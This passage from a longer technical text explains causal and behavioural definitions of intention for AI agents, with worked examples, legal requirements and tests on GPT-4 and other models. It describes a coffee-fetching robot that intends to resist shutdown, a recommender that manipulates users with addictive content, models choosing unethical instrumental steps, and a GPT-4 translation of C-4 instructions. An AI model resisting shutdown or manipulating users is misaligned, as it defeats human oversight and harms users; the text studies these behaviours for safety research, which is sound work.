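Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first find the variables that an agent intends to affect, and then select the best value that the action might give them. The second step is a problem because agents often act for a result that is merely good, and the best result may depend on luck. Ward and colleagues define intended outcomes directly, building their definition in three steps that cover a single outcome, several outcomes together, and outcomes that an agent intends only in some settings.

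### One outcome, then several

In the first version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent, provided that it also caused this outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. The payout is worth 10 to him, losing the garage is worth −4, and he does not care about the car, so burning the garage is worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were going to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he intends to collect the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so destroying the car is a side effect.

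This version can fail when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she does not care about. Each of the three benefits is worth 4 and the donation costs 7, so no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. Together, they give donating a net value of 5.

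| Benefits that Alice gets anyway | Value of keeping the money |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Any one | 4 |
| Any two | 8 |
| All three | 12 |

Guaranteeing one benefit would not stop Alice from donating, so she intends none of them under the first version. The second version therefore allows an intended outcome to be part of a smallest sufficient set, as in the earlier definition. Any two benefits form such a set, so she intends each of the three. The newsletter never belongs to such a set because leaving it out makes no difference.

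As with Louis's two bomb victims, agglomeration can fail. Alice intends each benefit but not all three together, because two are already enough.

### Outcomes in particular settings

The third step concerns luck. A spy in an enemy navy knows whether a minefield lies east or west of a submarine, and signals the submarine to go that way, wanting it to sail into the mines. The signal arrives 80% of the time. Otherwise, the submarine picks a direction at random. If the signal doesn't arrive and the submarine happens to sail into the mines, the spy wanted this outcome but did not bring it about.

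An ordinary intervention is too crude to separate these cases. Fixing the submarine's course as "east" would send it east even when the mines are in the west. Ward and colleagues therefore introduce the contextual intervention, which fixes a variable only in chosen settings. Let Y_π(e) be the value that Y takes in setting e when the agent follows policy π, and let w be a set of settings. The contextual intervention gives Y

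- the value Y_π(e), if e is in w;
- the value from its usual equation, if e is not in w.

After such an intervention, Y may depend on any background factor in the model. For example, the submarine's course may depend directly on whatever determined where the mines are.

The full definition compares the agent's policy π with a reference set of policies that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

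1. O is part of some set O⁺. Each variable Y in O⁺ has its own set of settings w_Y, and e belongs to the set of every variable in O.
2. For some policy π′ in the reference set, the expected utility of π is no higher than that of π′ when a contextual intervention gives each Y in O⁺ the value Y_π(e) throughout w_Y.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies condition 2.

Suppose the spy's utility is 1 if the submarine reaches the mines and 0 otherwise. Pointing towards the mines is worth 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9, and pointing away is worth 0.1. If the submarine were guaranteed to take the course it takes when the spy points towards the mines, in every setting where the signal arrives, pointing away would also be worth 0.9. It would be worth less if the guarantee left out any of these settings. Adding settings where the signal gets lost would make no difference, because the submarine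 takes the same course there under both policies. The spy therefore intentionally sends the submarine into the mines in exactly the settings where the signal arrives.

Condition 3 thus requires minimality of variables, which excludes side effects such as the newsletter, and minimality of settings, which excludes lucky accidents.

The settings also replace the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. For example, a robotic surgeon has a patient who will certainly die without an operation and has a 20% chance of surviving with one. If survival adds 10 to the robot's utility and operating subtracts 1, the expected utility is 1 for operating and 0 for withholding surgery. Guaranteeing survival in the settings where surgery would succeed raises the expected utility of withholding it to 2, above that of operating. Guaranteeing death in the other settings changes nothing, since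 the patient would die there anyway. The robot therefore intends the patient's survival in the first group of settings but not the patient's death in the second.

However, requiring settings to be minimal can exclude too much. Suppose that a doctor prescribes a drug that cures three types of patient, who make up 50%, 30% and 10% of all patients. A cure is worth 1 and the drug costs 0.15, so prescribing it is worth 0.75. If the first two types were guaranteed a cure, not prescribing would be worth 0.8, which is more than 0.75. No other pair of types would be enough. Under this requirement, the doctor therefore does not intend to cure the third type, although only the drug can cure them.

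The modeller can reverse this result by adding an irrelevant background factor that divides the first two types into eight groups, each with 10% of all patients. A cure must then be guaranteed for eight of the nine groups, and any eight are enough. Every group therefore belongs to some minimal set, so the doctor now intends to cure all of them. The doctor and the drug are unchanged, and an account of the doctor's reasons should not depend on how the modeller divides the patients. The problem arises only when a group adds less to expected utility than the action subtracts.

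### The recommender and its alternatives

Ward and colleagues say that a content recommender which shows everybody addictive content intentionally causes the user to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if the user watched regardless. Under Condition 3, whether the recommender intentionally causes this outcome depends heavily on the alternative policies in the reference set.

| Alternative to the addictive policy | Its expected utility | User for whom watching must be guaranteed | User whom the recommender intends to watch |
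|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | drama lover | drama lover |
| Always drama | 0.5 | comedy lover | comedy lover |
| The opposite of the user's taste | 0 | both | both |
| Matching the user's taste | 1 | neither | neither |

Compared with always showing comedy, the addictive policy makes a difference only for drama lovers. Comedy lovers would watch either way, so the recommender gains nothing by guaranteeing that they watch. The addictive policy has no advantage over matching the user's taste, so in that comparison the recommender intends nothing, as under the earlier definition.

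As with the man's choice of job, these answers are consistent because each involves a different contrast. A recommender rewarded only for watching has a reason to prefer addictive content to endless comedy, but no reason to prefer it to a good match. Suppose that looking up a user's taste reduces the recommender's utility by 0.01. It then has a reason to choose the addictive policy over matching, but its intention in doing so is to avoid that loss. Somebody who asks whether the recommender manipulates its users "on purpose" may well want to know about this comparison, which explains why it manipulates them instead of helping them.

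For larger reference sets, condition 2 requires a single suitable alternative, but condition 3 leaves unclear whether smaller sets must fail for this alternative or for every policy in the reference set. If they must fail for every policy, adding the matching policy to the reference set cancels every intention. If they must fail only for the chosen alternative, each alternative supports its own intentions, and a recommender compared with both "always comedy" and "always drama" intends both kinds of user to watch. This latter reading is the one-at-a-time comparison that gave the right answer for Daniel the philanthropist, but it still needs some limit on the alternatives.

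### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues find two faults in the earlier definition of intended outcomes. Under that definition, an agent may count as intending an outcome it cannot influence, and may not count as intending the outcome it acted to bring about. They illustrate both faults with a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender high utility whatever it shows.

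Suppose 40% of users are awake and prefer comedy, 40% are awake and prefer drama, and 20% are asleep. Users who are awake watch for one hour if the content suits them or is addictive. If the user is asleep, the app runs for three hours. Utility is the number of hours. The addictive policy has an expected utility of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4, and always showing comedy has an expected utility of 0.4 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.0.

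By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends to affect the number of hours, because always showing comedy would be worth 1.4 if that number were guaranteed. The addictive policy may lead to one hour or three. The recommender intends three because it is the better outcome, even though it happens only when the user is asleep and the choice of content makes no difference. The recommender does not intend the one hour, which was its only reason to prefer addictive content to comedy.

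Under the new definition, guaranteeing one hour for drama lovers who are awake is enough. The recommender intends this outcome in this setting and intends nothing when the user is asleep. The earlier definition could give a similar result with separate variables for waking and sleeping hours, but the modeller would need to notice in advance that they must be separated.

The new definition refines the earlier one. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable under the earlier definition, compared with some alternative, then it intentionally causes that variable's outcome in at least one setting.

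### Intended outcomes and actual causes

An agent should be able to intentionally cause only what it believes it causes. Stating this formally requires a definition of causation in a particular case, which is surprisingly hard to give. For example, suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it, while Billy waits nearby, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her throw.

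The definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, solves this by holding some facts fixed. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given setting if:

1. X = x and the outcome both happen.
2. There is some other value x′, and some set W of variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
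3. X is minimal, meaning that no part of it would meet the first two conditions.

Let S be 1 if Suzy throws, B be 1 if Billy throws, and H be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are B = 1 − S, and H = 1 if S or B is 1. Setting S to 0 makes Billy throw, so the bottle still shatters. But if B keeps its actual value of 0 while S is set to 0, the bottle doesn't shatter, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" is not a cause.

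Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's subjective model. Their proof considers a setting in which the agent intends the outcome, and replaces the agent's decision with that of the alternative policy, while any other variables guaranteed in that setting keep their actual values. If the outcome still happened, it would not need to be guaranteed in this setting, and condition 3 of the definition of intention would have excluded the setting. So the outcome does not happen, as the second condition for an actual cause requires. The third condition for an actual cause holds because the cause is a single decision.

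Ward and colleagues hold no other variables fixed in their own version of the proof. They also conclude, too strongly, that an agent never intends an outcome that would happen whatever it did. Suppose Billy has a sore arm, and Suzy assigns a utility of 10 to the bottle breaking, 10 to Billy not having to throw, and −1 to throwing herself. Her total utility if she throws is then 19.

| What happens even if Suzy does not throw | Value of not throwing |
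|---|---|
| Only what follows from the equations: Billy throws and breaks the bottle | 10 |
| Billy does not throw | 10 |
| The bottle breaks | 10 |
| Billy does not throw and the bottle breaks | 20 |

Only the last case would stop her from throwing, so she intends both to spare Billy and to break the bottle, even though the bottle would break whether or not she threw. The definition gives a sensible answer here, because if she had only wanted to spare Billy's arm, she could have hidden his rock. The theorem also still holds, because her throw is an actual cause once Billy's part is held fixed. The claim about unavoidable outcomes fails here, but it still gives the right result in the example of the sleeping user, where no other variable needs to be guaranteed.

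If Suzy cared only about the bottle and knew that Billy would break it, she would have no reason to throw, and by the definition she would not intend to break it. The definition gives a less plausible result in a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss. Jones poisons Smith. Black, who also wants Smith dead, stands ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones does not use the poison. If Jones knows nothing of this, Smith's death depends on the poison in his subjective model, so he intends to kill Smith. But if Jones is certain that Black would succeed, and cares only about Smith's death, then by the definition he does not intend to kill Smith, which a court would be very unlikely to accept as a defence.

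### The uncle on the road

The definition can handle the nervous driver who runs over his uncle because the theorem refers to the subjective model. In the original story the driver loses control, so he arguably makes no decision, but suppose that he decides whether to drive on or brake. In his subjective model, this decision affects a pedestrian, while his utility depends on a separate variable for his uncle's fate. The decision does not cause the uncle's death in this model, so by the theorem he does not intentionally cause it. He does not intend the pedestrian's death either, because it brings him nothing he wants. In the objective model, a single variable represents the fate of the pedestrian and the uncle. An observer who applied the definition to this model would wrongly conclude that the driver meant to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

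The answer changes if the decision is whether to set out for the uncle's house. In the driver's subjective model, setting out leads to the uncle's death, so he does intend to kill him. The uncle dies as a result of this decision, but not in the way the driver planned. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The definition correctly identifies what the driver intended when he left home, but it uses only his subjective model, so it does not determine whether the actual death was the one he intended.

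### Reading intentions off a diagram

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause a variable's outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through that variable to a utility. Without a path from the decision to the variable, the variable has the same value under every policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. Without a path from the variable to a utility, guaranteeing it brings no benefit. In either case, condition 3 excludes the outcome. Bob's decision influences the neighbour's car, but no arrow leads from the car to his utility, so the diagram alone shows that he does not intend to destroy it.

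This half of the result is called soundness. The other half, completeness, is that no stricter test based on the diagram alone could be correct. For any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome. In the proof, every variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent's utility is high only if the outcome variable is high. The proof then compares a decision that makes the outcome variable high with one that makes it low.

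Completeness does not imply that an agent intends everything on such a path. Suppose that Bob slightly regrets losing the car, which lowers his utility by 1. The diagram now has an arrow from the car to his utility. Burning the garage gives him a utility of 5, while leaving it alone would give him −1 if the car were destroyed anyway, so he still does not intend to destroy the car. The diagram alone is therefore enough to rule out intentions but not to establish them.

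The same paths determine where a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive, a notion from *Agent Incentives*. Here the question is whether it would matter to an agent if it could control one variable separately from everything else that its decision affects. Formally, there is such an incentive on a variable O if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision d such that

E_π*[U] ≠ E_π*[U, with O as it would have been under d].

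Bob has such an incentive on the payout, because burning the garage without receiving it would be worth −5 instead of 5. He also has one on the car, because his utility would rise from 5 to 6 if he could burn the garage while the car stayed as it would have been without the fire. The incentive therefore covers side effects that an agent would like to avoid, which the definition of intention excludes. The recommender has an incentive on whether the user watches, whichever optimal policy it follows, but it intends nothing when the addictive policy is compared with matching. The two notions share a graphical criterion, but in a given model an agent can have an incentive without an intention.

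The criterion matters for AI safety because it also covers instrumental goals. An AI system may pursue something nobody asked for, such as staying switched on, because it helps with the task it was given. Ward and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It must get beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist attempts to switch it off before it has finished. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each step subtracts 1, so the whole plan has a utility of 7.

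One alternative to this plan leaves out resisting shutdown. That alternative is worth −2 if somebody switches the robot off, but 8 if the robot is guaranteed to stay on. The robot therefore intends to stay on, and by the same calculation it intends to get the beans and operate the machine. Another alternative is to do nothing. In that case, guaranteeing only one or two of the steps would not produce any coffee, but guaranteeing all three would produce it and make doing nothing worth 10, so the robot again intends each step. It also intends the coffee itself, since doing nothing would be worth 10 if the coffee were guaranteed.

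### Requirements from the law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, used criminal law, mainly that of England and the United States, to draw up requirements for a definition of intention. He argued that definitions based on legal precedent would protect developers better than ones based on psychology or ethics, because a court would be more likely to accept them. Ward and colleagues check their definition against seven of his requirements.

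| Requirement | Does the definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Yes, by the theorem on actual causes |
| The result may be unlikely | Mostly, but rare settings can drop out |
| What counts is the agent's own view of causes and chances | Yes, because the model is subjective |
| Intention does not depend on success | Yes, if one considers all possible settings |
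| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Yes, in the coffee example |
| An agent can indirectly intend a side effect | No |
| Intending a future result requires commitment | In part, because the agent chooses a whole policy |

An assassin who shoots from a great distance meets the second requirement. Suppose he has a 1% chance of hitting, gains 1,000 units of utility from the death and loses 1 by shooting. Shooting then has an expected utility of 9. If the death were guaranteed in the settings where he would hit, not shooting would have an expected utility of 10, so he intends the death in those settings. The drug example shows that unlikely results are not always intended, because a rare way of succeeding can be left out of what the agent intends when more common ones are enough.

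The third requirement reflects how courts treat mistakes. Ashton describes a man who smuggled cannabis into Britain believing it was currency, which he wrongly thought was illegal to import. The court judged him on the facts as he believed them to be and found him not guilty. His subjective model contained no cannabis, so he could not have intended to import it.

If the assassin misses, the victim does not die in the actual setting, so the assassin does not intentionally cause a death there. Whether he attempted murder depends on whether he would intentionally cause the death in at least one setting that he considers possible. This test also works for attempts that could never succeed. For example, if the police sell somebody a fake bomb and the buyer gives it some chance of exploding, his subjective model includes settings in which it does. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, people in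 Britain can likewise be guilty of attempting the impossible.

The definition also handles conditional intentions, because it assigns intentions to settings. In the American case *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill anybody, because he would have killed only drivers who refused to give him their keys. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, although courts have accepted similar ones in other cases. Under the definition, he intended to kill in the settings where a driver refused, regardless of how likely a refusal was, because killing was his means of getting the car in those settings.

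### Direct and indirect intent

The definition clearly fails only one of the seven requirements, the one on side effects. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, where the result is the person's aim or a means to it, from indirect or oblique intent, where the result is an almost certain side effect. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal law, makes a similar distinction between acting "purposely" and acting "knowingly". Ward and colleagues set out to define only direct intent. Bob did not directly intend to destroy his neighbour's car, but a lawyer could say he obliquely intended to, because he knew the fire would destroy it.

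A person can also directly intend a means they disapprove of. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man offered a mayor a bribe to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The causal definition gives the same result, because if the mayor had taken a bribe anyway, the man would have had his evidence without offering one.

Whether excluding side effects is a fault depends on what the definition is for. Someone who has a tooth pulled knows that it will hurt. By Ashton's definition, the patient obliquely intends the pain, but in ordinary speech we would say only that the patient puts up with it. Even the law needs exceptions to oblique intent. For example, a father who throws his child from a burning house may be certain that the fall will cause serious injury, but the legal scholar J. C. Smith argued that a person does not obliquely intend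 a result when the purpose of the action is to avoid that result.

These cases suggest that oblique intent has more to do with blame than with reasons for acting. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent in general is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and has never been just a report of someone's state of mind. If they are right, a definition of an agent's reasons need not count foreseen side effects, but a court or a developer who wants to prevent harm must also consider them. They can do so by combining the two definitions, using Ward and colleagues' definition to identify the directly intended outcomes from which Ashton's formal test for oblique intent starts.

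### The student's job again

The coffee robot values only the coffee, but an end can also fail to count as intended when the agent values the means as well, as happened with the student who wants both good grades and a job. Studying is worth 19 to her. Not studying would be worth 10 if she got the job anyway and 20 if she got the grades anyway, so guaranteeing the grades is again enough by itself to make not studying the better choice. Contextual interventions do not help because there is only one setting, so she still does not count as intending to get the job.

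Adding a separate utility variable for the grades, as before, fixes this case too. But the added variable doesn't change her preferences or her choice, so whether she intends to get the job depends only on whether the modeller adds up her utilities in advance.

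## Inferring intention from behaviour

The subjective definition of intention requires the agent's causal model and utilities, which nobody can read directly off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, which an observer can apply by changing the environment and watching how the agent responds. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed to happen anyway. For example, an observer could guarantee Bob the insurance payout, and separately guarantee that his neighbour's car will be destroyed. If Bob stops burning his garage only in the first case, he intended the payout but not the destruction of the car. The observer does not need to know how much Bob values either outcome.

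Formally, let M be the objective model, Γ the agent's policy oracle, and π = Γ(M) the policy that the agent actually follows. A guarantee G selects some variables and, for each one, some settings. In those settings, it gives the variable the value it would have under π. Call the resulting model M_G. The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if

Γ(M_G) ≠ Γ(M)

for some guarantee G that covers every variable in O in setting e, and no smaller guarantee changes the policy. The model does not need any utility variables.

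### Why the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two premises:

1. The agent is robustly optimal for some utility function.
2. The agent follows π instead of an alternative only if π is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that a guarantee makes no difference to an agent that follows π, because π would have produced the same outcomes anyway. For example, burning the garage is worth 6 to Bob whether or not the insurer would have paid without a fire.

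Suppose a guarantee makes the agent switch from π to another policy π′. Since the agent is optimal, π′ must be at least as good as π under the guarantee. The guarantee does not change the value of π, so π′ with the guarantee is at least as good as π without it, which is the main condition of the subjective definition. Conversely, suppose this condition holds. If π′ with the guarantee is strictly better than π, an optimal agent must abandon π. If they are equally good, the agent abandons π by the second premise. The two tests therefore give the same result for every guarantee, so the same guarantees are minimal under both.

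The first premise implies that the agent learns of the guarantee and understands its consequences. A night watchman who does his rounds only to protect the goods will keep doing them if his employer has secretly emptied the warehouse. A robustly optimal agent would not make this mistake. The world-model theorems suggest that such an agent must have an accurate model of its environment, so the equivalence does not cover agents with false beliefs, like the driver who runs over his uncle.

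The second premise matters when an action carries no penalty. If the user will watch regardless of what the recommender shows, the recommender may keep showing addictive content because it has no reason to switch. An observer would then wrongly conclude that it never intended the user to watch. Even a tiny penalty for showing addictive content would give the recommender a reason to switch and prevent this mistake. The premise also excludes agents that have two equally good policies from the start. Such an agent might happen to switch policies when somebody guarantees tomorrow's weather, and would then count as intending the weather.

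The behavioural definition has no reference set, because the agent itself chooses what to do instead. The theorem therefore holds only if the reference set in the subjective definition includes every policy the agent might switch to. This brings back the problem with Daniel, the philanthropist, who counts as intending to help only the schools because he could switch to programme 2. An observer can get the more plausible answer by removing programme 2 and repeating the test, but must first decide that programme 2 is the wrong comparison.

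### Erratic and rigid systems

A system that answers at random easily passes a careless version of the test. If it picks one of five answers at random each time, its second answer will differ from its first 80% of the time, whatever the observer guarantees in between. The observer therefore needs to know how often the system changes its answer for no relevant reason.

Language models can fairly often change their preferred action without learning any new fact about their environment. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model at 240 points while it reasoned about its next move on a grid, added a sentence, and made it choose immediately. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct had a much larger effect, changing the preference in 62.5% of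 the analysed cases where the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95. The sentence changed nothing on the grid, so a change of action after an added sentence does not show that the agent has responded to a new fact.

One remedy is to compare the effect of a guarantee with the effect of an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Another is to stop assuming that the agent behaves optimally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that classical methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume the behaviour is optimal, while later ones model it as partly random. A graded test of intention could likewise measure how much a guarantee changes the probability of each action.

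Rigid systems have the opposite problem. A greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with her bill, and often completes the movement even if somebody removes the egg halfway. By the behavioural definition, she does not intend to retrieve the egg. That may be right for the goose, but the watchman behaves the same way until somebody tells him the warehouse is empty. A failure to adapt is evidence against an intention only if the agent knew of the guarantee and could have acted differently.

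A system can also change its output without changing its policy. A thermostat stops heating when the room is warm, but it follows the same rule throughout, so it does not meet the definition. A trained neural network also follows one fixed rule from inputs to outputs. To apply the definition to a language model, Ward and colleagues treat each prompt as describing a new environment and the response as the model's policy for that environment. If each room temperature were treated as a new environment, the thermostat would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They think that the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intentions to it.

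### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The character starts at the left end of the level, and the coin is normally at the right end. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues discuss an agent that was trained with the coin in varied positions and learned to collect it wherever it was. If the coin is always at the right end, training does not distinguish between the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end.

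Ward and colleagues apply their test to both agents. If the coin is directly in front of the first agent, so that getting it is guaranteed, the agent still runs to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. In the same situation, the second agent no longer heads for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

The first verdict is tentative because the agent might have several reasons for running to the right, just as Alice has three reasons to donate to charity and would still donate if she got one of the benefits anyway. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible, and that their test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. The agent might also fail to recognise a coin that isn't at the end of a level. But its behaviour is not simply rigid, since it still copes with enemies and obstacles when the coin is elsewhere,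 which is evidence that it has a different goal.

Game-playing agents are often "model-free", meaning that they learn which actions bring reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent can intend an outcome without having a model of the world. It draws on a definition that Quillien and German tested, under which an agent intended X if its attitude towards X caused X. It also suggests a test based on disappointment for agents that estimate their future reward. One could check, for example, whether this estimate falls when the agent misses the coin. This would provide evidence about the agent's goal even if its behaviour were too rigid to reveal it.

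### The ambulance, the banana and the monkey

Ward and colleagues also applied their definition to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In one dialogue, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends aspirin unless he is allergic. Its advice changes once medical help is guaranteed, so by the definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

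In another dialogue, the instructions give GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asks what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agrees that it is a good choice. If the user has suggested an apple, GPT-4 praises apples but keeps hinting at bananas. The apple version is a control, because it shows that GPT-4 does not abandon its strategy just because the user mentions a fruit.

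A third dialogue tests an instrumental goal. Ward and colleagues add to the instructions that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and ask GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 reasons that it must get the user to say "monkey" first, and hints at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user says "monkey", it moves on to "banana". Ward and colleagues count this as a change of policy, but an agent that planned both steps from the start would also move on after the first. A cleaner test would restart the conversation with a user who has already said "monkey", as in the banana dialogue.

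These dialogues were demonstrations on a single model. Ward and colleagues judged whether the meaning of the response had changed, but did not measure how often it changed after a relevant or an irrelevant sentence.

### Measured tests on more models

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* later reported larger tests on models from 2024 and earlier. One test used 669 multiple-choice questions, such as what to suggest to a user who is struggling to save money. Each question had two good answers, one neutral and two bad. If the model suggested making a budget, the researchers asked again, adding that the user had already made one. They counted the model as having a good intention if it first chose a good answer and then switched to the other good answer or the neutral one.

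Random answers would score 16%, because the first and second answers each have a 2/5 chance of being suitable. A system that always repeats itself would score 0%. The table shows scores on the questions about helpfulness, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

| System | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16% | 16% |
| OpenAI's davinci | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16% | 71% |
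| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 97% |

The best models clearly did not pass by chance. But GPT-3.5-turbo went from 16% to 71% after seeing two examples, which suggests that the test partly measures whether a model understands what the experimenter wants. A model may also switch simply because it is odd to recommend something the user has already done. The researchers added only sentences that guaranteed an outcome, so the test does not show how often an irrelevant sentence would have had the same effect.

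A second test used 915 scenarios to check whether models would adopt unethical instrumental goals. In one, the model has to help a user get a better job, and can advise them either to talk about their ambitions or to spread rumours about their boss. One version adds that the boss's job is the only suitable one. The researchers counted the model as intending the unethical step if it chose the rumours only in this version. GPT-4 met this kind of criterion in 27% of scenarios and GPT-3.5-turbo in 38%, while random choices would meet it in 25%.

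However, GPT-4 did not choose at random. In 82% of scenarios it chose the harmless action when the unethical one was unnecessary, and it switched in about a third of these cases once the unethical action became useful. The study attributes the difference between the two models to GPT-4's lower tolerance for unethical behaviour, not to worse reasoning. A low score alone fits either explanation, since a model might stay with the harmless action because it avoids unethical actions or because it fails to recognise that the unethical one would help.

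*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a word into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if the researchers also planted a representation of the word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model said the word was intentional. This suggests that the model uses its earlier internal states to decide whether it intended an output. The experiment concerns whether the model said something on purpose, which the causal definitions take for granted. It also shows that an experimenter can give a model a false impression of its own intentions.

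### When a translation becomes a refusal

In Ward and colleagues' most difficult case, a user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text that explains how to make the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translates it, but refuses when the user adds "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, since it refuses to translate once the user has this knowledge.

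Ward and colleagues offer two readings. The first is that the added sentence changed GPT-4's beliefs. Perhaps GPT-4 had not connected the French text with C-4, just as the driver had not connected the pedestrian with his uncle. If so, it did not intend to teach the user about explosives, and the definition gives the wrong result because the observer used the wrong subjective model. The second reading is that GPT-4 already knew what the text was about, but the mention of C-4 made it put more weight on avoiding harm and less on being helpful. Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 may then have intended to instruct the user.

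The second reading does not really support that conclusion. The theorem assumes that the agent has the same utility function before and after the guarantee, so if the sentence changed GPT-4's goals, its refusal is not evidence of why it originally translated the text. If its original goal was only to provide a translation, it would have translated the text for a user who already knew how to make C-4. The user's new knowledge would then be a side effect, like the destruction of the neighbour's car.

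As a further test, an observer could replace the guarantee with "I do not know how to make C-4". If GPT-4 still refused, the likely cause would be the mention of C-4, not the guarantee. To distinguish a change of belief from a change of goal, the observer could ask GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the French text describes. If it recognised the explosive at once, a change of belief would be less plausible. Neither test would be conclusive; for example, GPT-4 might recognise the explosive when asked about the text but not have recognised it while translating.

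### What counts as the same action

Even if a sentence conveys only the fact that the observer wants to guarantee, it can be hard to say whether a language model has changed what it is doing, because two differently worded replies may amount to the same action, and the same reply may amount to different actions in different situations. A language model's wording is also partly random, so a researcher who wants to compare two situations setting by setting must somehow keep this randomness the same in both.

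Shauli Ravfogel et al. and Ivi Chatzi et al. have proposed ways to do this for tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. In their causal model, the language model gives each possible token a score, a random number is added to each score, and the token with the highest total is produced. Researchers can then use the standard procedure for counterfactuals to work out which token the language model would have produced with a different prompt.

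*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) explains why the token-level method of inferring counterfactual behaviour can go wrong. Suppose an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. We want to predict what it would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to confront the animal. The token-level method makes "2" more likely because the agent chose "2" before, so it predicts a bolder action from a cautious one.

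Pona and colleagues add a variable for the kind of action, such as cautious or bold. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the observed kind of action to update the probabilities of the background factors that influence this variable.
2. Use the updated probabilities to predict the kind of action in the new situation.
3. Convert this prediction into probabilities for particular actions.

For the third step, suppose the agent facing the lion would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the second step predicts caution with probability 0.9, option 1 gets 0.9 · 0.3/0.5 = 0.54, option 3 gets 0.36, and option 2 gets the remaining 0.1. The method needs only samples of the model's output, not access to its internals.

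In one experiment, the researchers altered GPT-2-XL, an old and small language model, so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The token-level method also changed the person's most likely profession in 40% of cases, compared with 4% for the new method. In another experiment, they changed a word in the prompt for a Reddit comment. The comment's most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with the token-level method and 2% with the new method. The researchers had set their method to preserve exactly these features, which makes the results less surprising. When another language model chose the categories itself, the category changed in 27% of the GPT-2-XL comments with the new method, compared with 54% with the token-level method.

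The method gives tests of intention a clearer standard for what counts as a changed action. It also makes the observed kind of action more likely in the new situation, so a change that still occurs is less likely to be due to chance. But somebody must choose the categories, and this choice can determine the test's result. In the ambulance dialogue, GPT-4's action changes if "tell the user to call for help" and "recommend a drug" are separate categories, but not if both count as "give medical advice". The method also does not solve the problem with C-4, since better categories for the response do not prevent the added sentence from changing the model's beliefs or goals.

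### Measuring how far an agent promotes an outcome

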